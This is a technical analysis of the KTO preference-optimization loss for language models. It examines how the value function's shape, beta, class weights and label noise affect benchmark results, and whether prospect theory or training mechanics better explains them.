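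### What else the identity removes

The identity run looks like a test of risk neutrality, but it changes much more than that. Because KTO holds $z_0$ and the reference model constant, a straight value function with equal class weights gives the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[s_y\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $s_y$ is +1 for a desirable answer and −1 for an undesirable one. Neither $z_0$ nor $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ appears. The method has become SFT on the good answers combined with SFT in reverse on the bad ones, and its loss has no minimum, because training can always lower it further by making a bad answer less likely. One run has removed the reference point, the reference model, the curvature and the floor under the loss, so the collapse on BBH cannot be put down to any one of them.

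The result also fits poorly with prospect theory as an explanation. The human value function flattens slowly and never levels off, so it is closer to the identity than to the logistic function. If the identity failed because it kept lowering the probability of bad answers, a faithful copy of the human value function would probably fail for the same reason.

The human curve also has an infinite slope at the reference point, which is where every example starts if $z_0$ is zero. This slope may be why the curve made KTO's training numerically unstable.

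### Step size

The three functions also have different slopes at $u = 0$. At the start of training, the log-sigmoid gives twice the gradient of the logistic function, and the identity gives four times as much. All versions ran at the same learning rate, so under plain gradient descent the ablations would also have doubled or quadrupled the size of the first steps.

This probably matters less than it seems. The experiments used RMSProp, an optimizer that divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size and so cancels most of any constant difference in gradient size. It cannot cancel differences between examples in the same batch, where the shapes differ most. The shared learning rate was also DPO's default, and standard KTO usually does best at a higher one. If the log-sigmoid version, which borrows DPO's value function, needs a rate similar to DPO's, the shared rate suited it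 better than it suited standard KTO. So a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain why the log-sigmoid version did worse, although only a separate search for each shape could rule that out.

### Varying β

Ethayarajh and colleagues present $\beta$ as a measure of risk aversion because a higher value makes the curve flatten sooner. The table also gives the distance from the reference point at which an example's weight falls to half its maximum.

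| $\beta$ | Half-weight distance (nats) | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 176 | 57.3 | 54.0 | 33.2 | 49.8 |
| 0.1 | 17.6 | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 58.3 | 45.0 | 32.7 | 51.8 |

Making the curve flatten ten times later had little effect. BBH fell by 2.8 points, GSM8K stayed the same, and the HumanEval differences are too small to interpret on a test of 164 problems. Making it flatten five times sooner lowered GSM8K by 8.5 points, or 1.7 standard errors with 200 questions.

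With $\beta = 0.01$, an answer 40 nats from the reference point gets 96% of the maximum weight, so the value function is almost straight over that range. This version still beat DPO by 14 points on GSM8K and 5.7 on BBH, while the fully straight version collapsed. KTO may therefore need the value function to level off somewhere, but not as early as it does by default. This inference depends on how large the rewards became, which the paper does not report. A lower $\beta$ restrains the policy less, so the rewards may have grown until many examples saturated anyway.

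The recommended settings fit a training explanation better than a psychological one. The suggested range is 0.01 to 0.10 for larger models that have been through SFT and 0.10 to 1.00 for smaller models that have not. For Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on UltraFeedback, the recommended value is 0.10 after SFT and 0.50 without it. The feedback and any attitude to risk behind it are the same in both cases, and only the model's starting point differs.

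### Why a concave loss worked in BCO

The log-sigmoid version of KTO is a binary cross-entropy loss with $z_0$ as its threshold, so it is BCO with a different threshold and no prompt weighting. Yet Jung and colleagues found that cross-entropy with their reward shift matched or beat DPO and KTO in several comparisons. One of these used Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, which is close to the setup of the KTO ablations.

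The two papers' results partly agree, since a cross-entropy loss performs about as well as DPO in both. Their results differ for standard KTO, which was far ahead of DPO in one paper and level with it or behind it in the other. In other groups' comparisons, KTO's lead over DPO also varied with the starting model and the benchmark, so this difference may have little to do with the value function.

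The threshold could explain some of the rest, because a badly placed threshold does more harm with a concave function. In the earlier example, good answers had lost 30 nats and bad ones 50 while $z_0$ stayed at zero. The logistic function then gives a good answer about 7 times the weight of a bad one, whereas the log-sigmoid gives it 142 times, so the bad answers hardly count and training is close to SFT. With BCO's threshold, the midpoint of −40, each function weights good and bad answers equally. This fits Jung and colleagues' finding that plain cross-entropy fell short of DPO until they added the shift.

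Jung and colleagues also trained their models differently, using AdamW at twice the learning rate and starting from models already fine-tuned on the preferred answers. They measured only how often a judge preferred the model's answers, but this cannot fully explain the different results, because the log-sigmoid version of KTO also did worse on AlpacaEval 2. Training the logistic function and the log-sigmoid with each of the two thresholds, at separately tuned learning rates, would show which difference matters.

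### Examples that contradict the policy

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute KTO's advantage on preference data partly to how it handles noise. They prove that the update vanishes at extreme rewards because the gradient contains the factor $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, which goes to zero at either extreme. If a desirable answer has a very negative reward, its label conflicts with everything else the policy has learned and may well be wrong. KTO barely updates on such an example, whereas DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly, so much of its update comes from pairs that may be mislabelled.

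The same mechanism also discards examples that are correct but hard. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a lower $\beta$ and more epochs to limit the underfitting. They expect DPO to do better on clean, consistent preferences and KTO to do better on noisy ones. They take KTO's wins as a sign that public datasets are noisy, but they did not test this by adding noise. The $\beta$ sweep gives some reason to doubt this explanation, because at $\beta = 0.01$ KTO discards only examples that are hundreds of nats from the reference point, and its GSM8K score did not drop.

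They also prove a theorem about people who disagree. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators, more than half, prefers answer $y_a$ to $y_b$, and the rest prefer $y_b$. The DPO loss for this prompt is lowest when

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_a \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b \mid x)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}$$

If the reference model favours the minority's choice $y_b$ strongly enough, the trained policy still produces it more often than the majority's choice. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a 60% majority, the first factor on the right is 58, so the reference model has to favour $y_b$ by more than 58 to 1, or about 4 nats. The log-probabilities of two long answers can easily differ by that much. With a 90% majority, the difference has to exceed about 22 nats.

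For KTO with equal class weights of $\lambda$, the total loss on the two answers is

$$\lambda\big[1 - (2p-1)\,\sigma(\beta(r_a - z_0)) + (2p-1)\,\sigma(\beta(r_b - z_0))\big]$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are their implied rewards. Since $2p-1$ is positive, the loss always falls as $y_a$ becomes more likely and $y_b$ less likely. The best policy produces $y_a$ every time, even if the majority is 51%.

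The KTO paper presents always siding with the majority as a better worst case than DPO's. But this also removes all restraint on moving away from the reference model. DPO keeps that restraint because its answer is the exact solution to the RLHF problem, which deliberately penalizes leaving the reference model. Always siding with the majority is also hard to defend when people disagree because their tastes differ, and the paper's impact statement concedes that it conflicts with many theories of fairness.

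The theorem also does not depend on the S shape. With the identity as the value function, the loss is a constant plus $(2p-1)\beta(r_b - r_a)$, which leads to the same all-or-nothing policy. With the log-sigmoid, the loss is lowest where $\sigma(\beta(r_a - z_0)) = p$, which gives a finite reward that reflects the size of the majority. So a risk-neutral value function shares the property that separates KTO from DPO here.

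The theorem describes the end point of training, and one epoch at a low learning rate may stop far short of it. At the start, when all rewards are zero, both losses push towards $y_a$ with a net force proportional to $2p - 1$.

### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Statisticians have a general explanation for these results. A classification loss $\ell$ is symmetric if $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ equals the same constant $K$ for every score $z$. If a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the expected loss on an example is

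$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon K$$

Because $1-\sigma(u)$ and $\sigma(u)$ add up to 1, the noise only shrinks KTO's loss and adds a constant, so the same model minimizes it as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. The two terms of the log-sigmoid loss don't have a constant sum. They add up to 1.39 at a score of 0 and to 4.04 at a score of 4, so under noise the loss penalizes a confident model even when the model is right.

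Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, applied this theory to preference pairs. Annotators may make one kind of error more often than the other, for example by favouring a well-known model's answers regardless of quality. Using the fact that swapping the two answers in a pair flips the label, they show that this noise has the same effect as if both kinds of error were equally common. They also prove that a policy improves on the reference model if its implied rewards rank answers correctly, and that the usual symmetric losses achieve this even with noisy labels, given unlimited data. However, a symmetric loss recovers only the ranking, not how much better one answer is, which is why KTO's best policy treats a 51% majority like a 99% one.

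KTO's single labels cannot be swapped in this way, but the same algebra applies. If a fraction $\varepsilon_D$ of the good answers are mislabelled, their expected loss is $(1-2\varepsilon_D)$ times the clean loss plus a constant, and the same holds for the bad answers with their own error rate. With 10% of good answers and 30% of bad answers mislabelled, training behaves on average as if the labels were clean and the class weights were 0.8 and 0.4, so the noise changes the balance between the classes but not the direction in which any answer moves.

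This theory cannot explain the whole ablation table, because the identity is also symmetric: its loss, $1-z$, has values at $z$ and $-z$ that always add up to 2. Nishimori and colleagues included it in a test where a small network learned which of two handwritten digits was larger. They drew the labels at random from the usual choice model and then flipped a share of them. The table for this test gives accuracy on new pairs, averaged over five seeds. The ramp is a straight line between two flat ends.

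| Value function | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
| Identity | 77.7 | 74.0 | 61.6 |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |
| Logistic | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |

The identity function lost the fewest points to noise, 16 compared with 31 for the log-sigmoid, but it started much lower. Symmetry limited the loss, and the symmetric functions that were also bounded learned the task far better.

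The same paper contains a cleaner test of the value function's shape in language models than KTO's own ablation, because its loss for pairs has no estimated reference point or class weights. That loss is $1 - \sigma(\beta r_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta r_\theta(x,y_l))$, which is DPO with the log-sigmoid replaced by the logistic function. Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets and flipped up to 40% of the labels. GPT-4o mini compared the models' answers with reference answers. Robust DPO (rDPO) corrects DPO's loss using the true share of flipped labels.

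| Dataset | Method | No flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Anthropic HH | rDPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 81.0 | 79.7 |
| Anthropic HH | Ramp | 85.5 | 85.1 | 82.4 | 79.7 |
| Anthropic HH | Logistic | 85.8 | 84.4 | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| UltraFeedback | DPO | 60.3 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| UltraFeedback | rDPO | 60.4 | 58.1 | 56.6 | 55.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Ramp | 61.2 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 59.5 |
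| UltraFeedback | Logistic | 63.3 | 63.5 | 62.8 | 60.7 |

The logistic function beat DPO in every column. Its lead grew from 1.3 to about 2.5 points on Anthropic HH and from 3.0 to more than 5 on UltraFeedback as soon as the labels became noisy. The noise account predicts this, but the psychological account gives no reason why the benefit of matching human valuation should depend on how many labels are randomly flipped. The ramp also did at least as well as DPO throughout, even though its sensitivity drops abruptly to zero at a fixed distance instead of diminishing gradually, a pattern no one has proposed as a description of human judgment.

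Noise may not be the only reason for the lead. The lead was present even without flipped labels, although real preference labels already contain errors. More puzzlingly, rDPO did no better than DPO even though it was given the true error rate. Its correction also recovers the clean loss on average, so it should have helped if cancelling random errors were enough. The win rates are averages over ten seeds, but the seeds varied only the generated answers, so they don't capture differences between training runs. The flips were random, while real annotators make more mistakes on answers that are close in quality, as Nishimori and colleagues point out.

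### A limit on pushing answers down

Saturation also acts as implicit regularisation, because it limits how far training moves the policy. This matters most for undesirable answers, which usually share correct grammar, sensible formatting and some sound reasoning with good answers. Lowering the probability of an undesirable answer a little can make the model less likely to repeat its faults, but lowering it indefinitely also suppresses the parts that the model needs.

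*SLIME* makes this case without any appeal to psychology. It blames over-penalised rejected answers for "formatting collapse", which would fit the identity version of KTO, with its 6.1 on BBH and intact arithmetic. The *SLIME* loss contains an explicit penalty for making the tokens of a rejected answer too unlikely:

$$\lambda_l\,\mathbb{E}_{t \in y_l}\Big[\mathrm{softplus}\big(-\log\pi_\theta(t \mid x) - \delta\big)^{p}\Big]$$

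Here $\mathrm{softplus}(a) = \log(1+e^a)$, $\delta$ sets a threshold and $p$ sets how steeply the penalty rises beyond it. At the paper's settings of $\delta = 1.25$ and $p = 2.5$, and before multiplying by $\lambda_l$, the penalty is 0.04 for a token with 90% probability and 21 for one with 1% probability. The loss also stops separating a pair once the preferred answer's log-probability is 1.5 nats above the rejected one's. KTO's saturation is weaker. It stops lowering a bad answer's probability, but nothing raises that probability again if updates from other examples lower it further.

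The log-sigmoid provides the same protection as the logistic function, since both have a slope of 0.018 at $u = 4$. Regularisation of rejected answers can therefore explain why the identity collapsed but not why the log-sigmoid fell behind. Noise tolerance can explain why the log-sigmoid fell behind but not why the identity collapsed, because the identity and the logistic function are both symmetric. Together, the two mechanisms account for the main pattern in the ablation table. Regularisation flattens the curve where the policy agrees with the label, and noise tolerance flattens it where the policy disagrees. A function that is flat in both places is S-shaped whether or not people value things that way.

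### Three utilities for image models

The most direct comparison of attitudes to risk comes from image generation. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis et al., 2024) adapts KTO to diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many steps. The method, Diffusion-KTO, applies the loss to single steps because computing the probability of a finished image would require summing over every possible path to it.

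*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* compares three utility functions for fine-tuning Stable Diffusion v1-5 on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human choices between images. The function labeled loss-averse is the log-sigmoid, but its concave shape represents risk aversion in prospect theory, where loss aversion is a separate property. The risk-seeking function is its mirror image, $-\log\sigma(-u)$, which is convex everywhere and has slopes of 0.018, 0.5 and 0.98 at $u = -4$, 0 and 4. The third is KTO's logistic function. The fine-tuned models were scored on 3,500 prompts with PickScore, a model trained to predict human choices between images. The logistic function scored highest, but the paper shows the scores only in a chart.

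In a toy experiment comparing the functions, small diffusion models learned to generate points on a plane and were then fine-tuned on desirable points from one cluster and undesirable points from another just below it. With the log-sigmoid, the model avoided the undesirable cluster so strongly that it overshot the desirable one. With the convex function, the result was much the same as with SFT, and the model still generated some undesirable points. The logistic function fell in between. The slopes alone would not have predicted the convex result, since that function pushes hardest on undesirable examples that the model already avoids. However, it has little effect on undesirable examples that the model strongly favours, which may be why some of them remained.

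Li and colleagues describe their method in terms of human utility, but they explain the ranking by step size. The log-sigmoid shrinks the update when the reward is high, the convex function shrinks it when the reward is low, and the logistic function does both, which they say makes it more robust to noisy and contradictory preferences. They counted an image as desirable if anyone had preferred it even once, so many images labeled desirable had also lost comparisons. A noise-tolerant loss should do well on such contradictory labels.

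Human judges preferred Diffusion-KTO's images to those of a DPO-trained model 69% of the time, but they compared complete methods, not the three utility functions. Li and colleagues describe the choice of utility function as an open question.

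## Loss-aversion weights and class balance

Prospect theory's most precise prediction about KTO is that, because of loss aversion, bad examples should get about 2.25 times the weight of good ones. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which human loss aversion ranges from 1.8 to 2.7, depending on the domain.

### Weights on labels

KTO assigns $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ by label, so they are formally class weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues justify calling them loss-aversion parameters by arguing that desirable examples should be gains and undesirable ones losses by the end of training. But the weights matter most early in training, before the rewards of the two classes have separated. At the first step, every implied reward is zero, so no example is a gain or a loss, but the weights already set the balance between raising the probability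 of desirable answers and lowering that of undesirable ones. Once the classes are far apart, the loss has saturated and both classes' gradients are small.

The argument is also missing a change of sign. For an undesirable answer, KTO applies the value function to $z_0 - r_\theta$, which is positive when the policy has learned to avoid the answer. If training fully succeeds, every example is on the gains side of the value function, so a true loss-aversion coefficient would not apply to any of them.

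Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a more faithful scheme for future work, which would give a desirable answer more weight when its reward is below $z_0$ than when it is above. As before, let $u$ measure how strongly the policy agrees with a label. Applied to both classes, the scheme would use the value function

$$v(u) = \begin{cases} \sigma(u) - \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if } u \ge 0 \\ \lambda\big(\sigma(u) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big) & \text{if } u < 0 \end{cases}$$

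With $\lambda = 2.25$, this function puts extra weight on the examples that the policy contradicts, many of which may be mislabelled. This conflicts with the noise-tolerance explanation of KTO, because loss aversion breaks the symmetry that makes the logistic function robust to random label errors.

The sign-based scheme seems to be untested. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces DynamicKTO, a variant that adjusts $\beta$ to the type of question but still assigns the class weights by label. The closest test is the log-sigmoid version of KTO, which did clearly worse than standard KTO on GSM8K and BBH. Its concave curve makes a loss count 1.6 times as much as an equal gain at a distance of $u = 1$ and 4.9 times as much at $u = 4$. This result is only weak evidence against loss aversion, because the log-sigmoid also removes the saturation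 on the losses side.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) places KTO's loss aversion in the value function instead of the weights, "encoding loss aversion through asymmetric saturation". But the logistic function saturates equally on both sides, and the asymmetry created by a positive $z_0$ favours good examples.

### The $\lambda_D$ sweep

Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024) fixed $\lambda_U$ at 1 and varied $\lambda_D$ in their ablations on Zephyr-β-SFT. The data had equal numbers of good and bad answers, so $1/\lambda_D$ is the degree of loss aversion.

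| $\lambda_D$ | Loss aversion ($\lambda_U/\lambda_D$) | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 57.4 | 47.0 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 30.3 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 0.75 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 0.50 | 58.1 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.3 |

The human median of 2.25 corresponds to a $\lambda_D$ of 0.44, just below the lowest value in the sweep, and the range of 1.8 to 2.7 corresponds to 0.37 to 0.56. The setting of 0.5 is therefore about as loss-averse as people are. On BBH, it scored 22.1 points below equal weights and 15.8 below the SFT model. These gaps are far larger than sampling error, although each setting had only one training run.

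GSM8K scores were also highest at equal weights ($\lambda_D = \lambda_U = 1$). If the test had 200 questions, the 6.5-point drop at $\lambda_D = 0.5$ is about 1.3 standard errors and the 10.5-point drop at $\lambda_D = 2$ is about 2.1. The HumanEval differences are too small to interpret. Because $\lambda_U$ stayed at 1, raising $\lambda_D$ also raised the total weight, but RMSProp cancels most of a constant change in gradient size.

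A simple decomposition may explain the collapse. Let $g_D$ and $g_U$ be the average gradients that make good and bad answers more likely. Early in training, when all examples are near the reference point, KTO moves the policy in the direction

$$\lambda_D g_D - \lambda_U g_U = \frac{\lambda_D + \lambda_U}{2}\,(g_D - g_U) + \frac{\lambda_D - \lambda_U}{2}\,(g_D + g_U)$$

The first term trains the policy to distinguish good answers from bad ones. The second is SFT on all the answers, good and bad, and its sign depends on which weight is larger. At $\lambda_D = 0.5$ the second term is negative, so training pushes the model away from everything the answers share, including sensible formatting. The scores fit this explanation. GSM8K stayed above the SFT model's 39.0, while BBH, where the form of the answer matters, fell sharply.

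When $\lambda_D$ is larger than $\lambda_U$, the second term holds the policy close to the data. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) identifies the same effect in reinforcement learning on stored answers, where shifting the baseline (the number subtracted from each reward) adds an SFT term that keeps the policy from straying too far from what the data cover. Too much of this term should make KTO behave more like SFT. At $\lambda_D = 2$, KTO scores 43.0 on GSM8K and 45.3 on BBH, close to the SFT model's 39.0 and 46.3.

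The version of KTO without a reference model also fits. Its best setting was $\lambda_D = 1.75$, much higher than for standard KTO. A larger SFT term would plausibly help when there is no reference model to restrain the policy.

The decomposition doesn't explain everything in the sweep. BBH fell by 7.2 points between $\lambda_D = 1$ and 1.33 and then stayed the same up to 2, which is odd if the shift towards SFT is gradual. Repeated runs would show whether the drop at 1.33 is real.

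### The recommended ratio

For general use, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D n_D}{\lambda_U n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad examples. With one good example for every ten bad ones, this gives a $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15 when $\lambda_U$ is 1. Hugging Face recommends a slightly narrower range, 1 to 4/3.

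After the correction for class sizes, the range corresponds to a loss aversion between 0.67 and 1, whereas the human value is above 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this and call it gain sensitivity. They suggest that most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones, but that the reverse might hold for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where $\lambda_D n_D < \lambda_U n_U$ may work better. Both the explanation and the exception depend on what a task rewards, so a developer could follow the advice without knowing how annotators feel about losses.

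The range comes from experiments. On imbalanced samples from SHP (a dataset built from Reddit votes), Anthropic HH and OpenAssistant, an effective ratio of 4:3 worked best, whichever class was in the minority. On imbalanced samples from UltraFeedback, the best ratio was 1:1. The appendix gives these ratios without the scores, so it is unclear how much the choice matters. The datasets of human feedback needed less weight on bad examples than UltraFeedback, which has synthetic labels. One would expect the opposite if annotators' own loss aversion determined the best weights.

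The raw weights vary far more than the effective ratio. To get a 4:3 effective ratio, $\lambda_U/\lambda_D$ has to be 0.075 when bad examples outnumber good ones by ten to one, and 7.5 when good examples outnumber bad ones by ten to one. The supposed loss-aversion coefficient changes by a factor of 100 because the class sizes changed, even though the same people labeled the examples.

The psychological explanation has persisted despite these results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that a thumbs-down should produce a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up because people feel losses more strongly than gains. It then lists both weights as 1 by default and suggests that users can raise the weight for bad answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend the opposite for most tasks.

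If the BCO paper correctly reports the weights for its KTO runs on HelpSteer2, those runs accidentally tested human-like loss aversion, and KTO's poor results are weak evidence against it.

### Training with few good examples

KTO's most striking result on imbalanced data comes from Llama-7B. Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discarded up to 90% of the good answers and kept all the bad ones. At the extreme, with one good answer for every ten bad ones, they set $\lambda_U = 1$ and $\lambda_D = 13.33$. The effective ratio was

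$$\frac{13.33 \times 1}{1 \times 10} = 1.33$$

or 4:3, the best ratio for those datasets. KTO still matched or beat DPO, which had the full data.

The result shows that KTO can work under severe class imbalance when its weights correct for it. It provides little evidence about loss aversion, since the weights made the rare good answers count for more in total than all the bad ones. The paper doesn't report a run on the same data with equal weights, so we can't tell how much the correction helped. DPO was also a weak baseline on this model, since it added little after SFT and, without SFT, did worse than KTO.

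Jindal and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the diffusion language model they had used to compare reference points. They removed examples from one class of kto-mix-14k at a time and set the weights so that $\lambda_D n_D = \lambda_U n_U$. Removing good examples lowered the win rate much more than removing bad ones. This is evidence against the claim in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that bad examples are more informative.

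Jindal and colleagues compare the pattern to the gain sensitivity in the KTO paper, but that finding is different because it means that good examples deserve more total weight. This experiment kept the total weights equal and changed only the number of distinct examples, so it shows that losing examples from one class does more harm without showing which class deserves more weight. They leave a principled choice of the weights to future work.

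The small batches may also have contributed. The weights balance the two classes over a whole epoch, but Jindal and colleagues trained on eight examples at a time. At a ratio of one good example to ten bad ones, 47% of randomly drawn batches would contain no good example, and training on them would only lower the probability of bad answers. When bad examples are scarce, training on a batch without any is SFT on good answers, which is much safer. An experiment with larger batches, or with a fixed number of examples from each class in every batch, could separate this effect from the value of the examples.

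### Reweighting and resampling

An older way to balance two classes is to repeat examples from the smaller one or discard examples from the larger one. In KTO, repeating every good example $k$ times multiplies the good examples' contribution to the total loss by $k$, exactly as setting $\lambda_D = k$ would. A developer could therefore get any benefit that the weights bring through the total loss by copying rows in the dataset.

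Weighting the good examples and repeating them can still differ in practice, because training uses batches. In the Llama-7B run, a batch of 32 would contain about three good examples on average, each with a weight of 13.33. A batch with only one has an effective good-to-bad ratio of 0.43, which weights losses about as heavily as people do, while a batch with six has a ratio of 3.1. About 5% of batches have no good examples at all. With repetition, a typical batch would contain 15 to 21 good examples, and the ratio would stay much closer to 4:3. But an epoch would contain about twice as many updates, and the policy would be trained on each good answer 13 times. Repetition would also change the mix of mismatched answers that KTO uses to estimate $z_0$.

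The methods differ in gradient noise and training time, and neither difference has a counterpart in prospect theory. The original experiments did not compare the two methods.

Research on reinforcement learning treats the two methods as interchangeable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), which trains language models on stored good and bad answers, shows that changing the baseline has the same effect as changing the share of good examples. If rewards are +1 and −1 and the baseline is $c$, good answers have a weight of $1-c$ and bad ones a weight of $1+c$. A share $p$ of good examples then acts like a share of

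$$\tilde p = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1+c)}$$

A baseline of −1 is equivalent to discarding the bad examples. KTO's 4:3 ratio corresponds to a baseline of −0.14, and human loss aversion would correspond to a baseline of 0.38. The paper reports that choosing the effective share carefully, by adjusting either the data or the baseline, can raise accuracy.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes two related methods. One randomly drops bad answers when they outnumber the good ones in a group. The other weights each answer by $\exp(A/T)$, where $A$ is the answer's advantage over the group average and $T$ is set to 1. An answer with an advantage of +1 gets 7.4 times the weight of one with an advantage of −1. This weighting favors good examples much more strongly than KTO does, and its justification doesn't involve human attitudes to gains.

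Weights can also depend on how good or bad an individual answer is. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that KTO could give more weight to extreme scores when the data has numerical ratings. *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a version for pairs, multiplying the loss on each pair by the difference between the two answers' reward model scores, raised to a power between 0 and 1. On Anthropic HH, ordinary DPO raised Alpaca-7B's average score by 0.058, and the weighted version with a power of 0.5 raised it by 0.107, both measured by a reward model that had not supplied the weights. The weights applied equally to the preferred and rejected answers in a pair, so the improvement came from giving more weight to pairs with larger score differences, not from loss aversion.

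### Loss aversion when annotators disagree

The class weights also affect how KTO treats an answer that some people like and others dislike. A theorem shows that, with equal weights, KTO favors the majority's preference, however small the majority. The proof keeps the two weights separate until its last step, so it also shows how loss aversion would affect the result.

Suppose a share $q$ of the labels on an answer are good. Its expected loss is a constant plus

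$$\big[(1-q)\lambda_U - q\lambda_D\big]\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big)$$

Training raises the answer's probability only if the bracket is negative, which means that

$$\frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D} < \frac{q}{1-q} \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad q > \frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D + \lambda_U}$$

When a share $p$ of annotators prefers one of two answers, the majority's choice has $q = p$ and the minority's has $q = 1-p$. The table shows which answers become more likely at three levels of loss aversion.

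| $\lambda_U/\lambda_D$ | Share of good labels needed | 55% majority | 65% majority | 75% majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 69.2% | Neither | Neither | Majority's choice |
| 1 | 50% | Majority's choice | Majority's choice | Majority's choice |
| 0.75 | 42.9% | Both | Majority's choice | Majority's choice |

With human-like loss aversion, KTO pushes down both answers to a prompt unless more than about 69% of annotators agree. The lost probability moves to other answers, which may have no labels. On contentious prompts, the policy would therefore learn to avoid the labelled answers without learning what to produce instead. A 4:3 ratio in favour of good examples reinforces both answers when the majority is under 57%.

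Under the sign-based scheme, the same disagreement would leave both answers at the reference point. With $\lambda = 2.25$ and a 60% majority, raising the majority's choice above the reference point has an expected value proportional to $0.6 - 0.4 \times 2.25 = -0.3$. Lowering it is even worse, and moving the minority's choice in either direction also reduces expected value. A loss-averse person likewise turns down an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning. Under both schemes, the majority's choice rises only if the majority exceeds 69%, but below that threshold KTO's class weights push both answers down.

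The right weights depend on why one class is scarce, which can't be determined from the label counts or from prospect theory. In the Llama-7B run, weights of 13.33 and 1 lower the threshold to 7%, so an answer becomes more likely if more than 7% of its labels are good. That is reasonable there because the researchers had randomly discarded nine in ten good labels, and a 7% share of good labels in the remaining data corresponds to 43% in the original data. But suppose a deployed model gets ten times as many bad labels as good ones because most of its answers really are bad. A developer who follows the recommended range and sets $\lambda_D$ to 10 lowers the threshold to 9%. Training would then reinforce a kind of answer that only one user in ten likes.

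### Safety tasks

Preventing harmful output is the most plausible use for loss-averse weights. If giving a harmful answer is nine times as bad as withholding a good one, weights of $\lambda_U = 9$ and $\lambda_D = 1$ set the threshold at 90% good labels, so training suppresses any answer that more than 10% of raters consider harmful. This is ordinary cost-sensitive classification, in which the ratio of the weights comes from the consequences of each error. It would match prospect theory's estimate of 2.25 only by coincidence.

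Ethayarajh and colleagues did not test their suggested exception for toxicity. Their $\lambda_D$ sweep is a reason for caution, since even a loss aversion of 2 severely damaged performance on BBH. A safety team might therefore do better to add good refusals to the data than to raise the weight on bad answers further, because the policy would then have examples of what to produce instead.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, found that models trained with DPO often comprehend one answer in a preference pair better than the other, which makes them less safe. Their method uses mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, to set how strongly the model is trained on each answer, and they report better safety with competitive general abilities. The balance between good and bad answers does seem to matter for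 safety, but this method adapts it to how well the model comprehends the data instead of applying a fixed aversion to losses.

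## Probability weighting and a moving reference model

KTO uses prospect theory's value function but omits its weighting function, which describes how people misjudge probabilities. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), a later paper that shares two authors with KTO, uses the weighting function to explain why models usually learn more from their own newly generated answers than from a fixed dataset.

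### How people weight probabilities

In the 1992 version of prospect theory, people distort cumulative probabilities. If $a$ is the true probability of winning at least a certain amount, they act as if it were

$$\Omega(a) = \frac{a^\gamma}{\big(a^\gamma + (1-a)^\gamma\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

A person with $\gamma = 1$ perceives probabilities accurately. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates of $\gamma$ were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The decision weight on a gain is $\Omega$ of the probability of that gain or a better one, minus $\Omega$ of the probability of a better one. The weight on a loss is calculated the same way, with "worse" in place of "better".

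Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a gamble that has two possible gains and one possible loss. With the median parameters, the weights are:

| Outcome | Probability | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|
| Win 100 dollars | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Win 50 dollars | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Lose 100 dollars | 0.20 | 0.26 |

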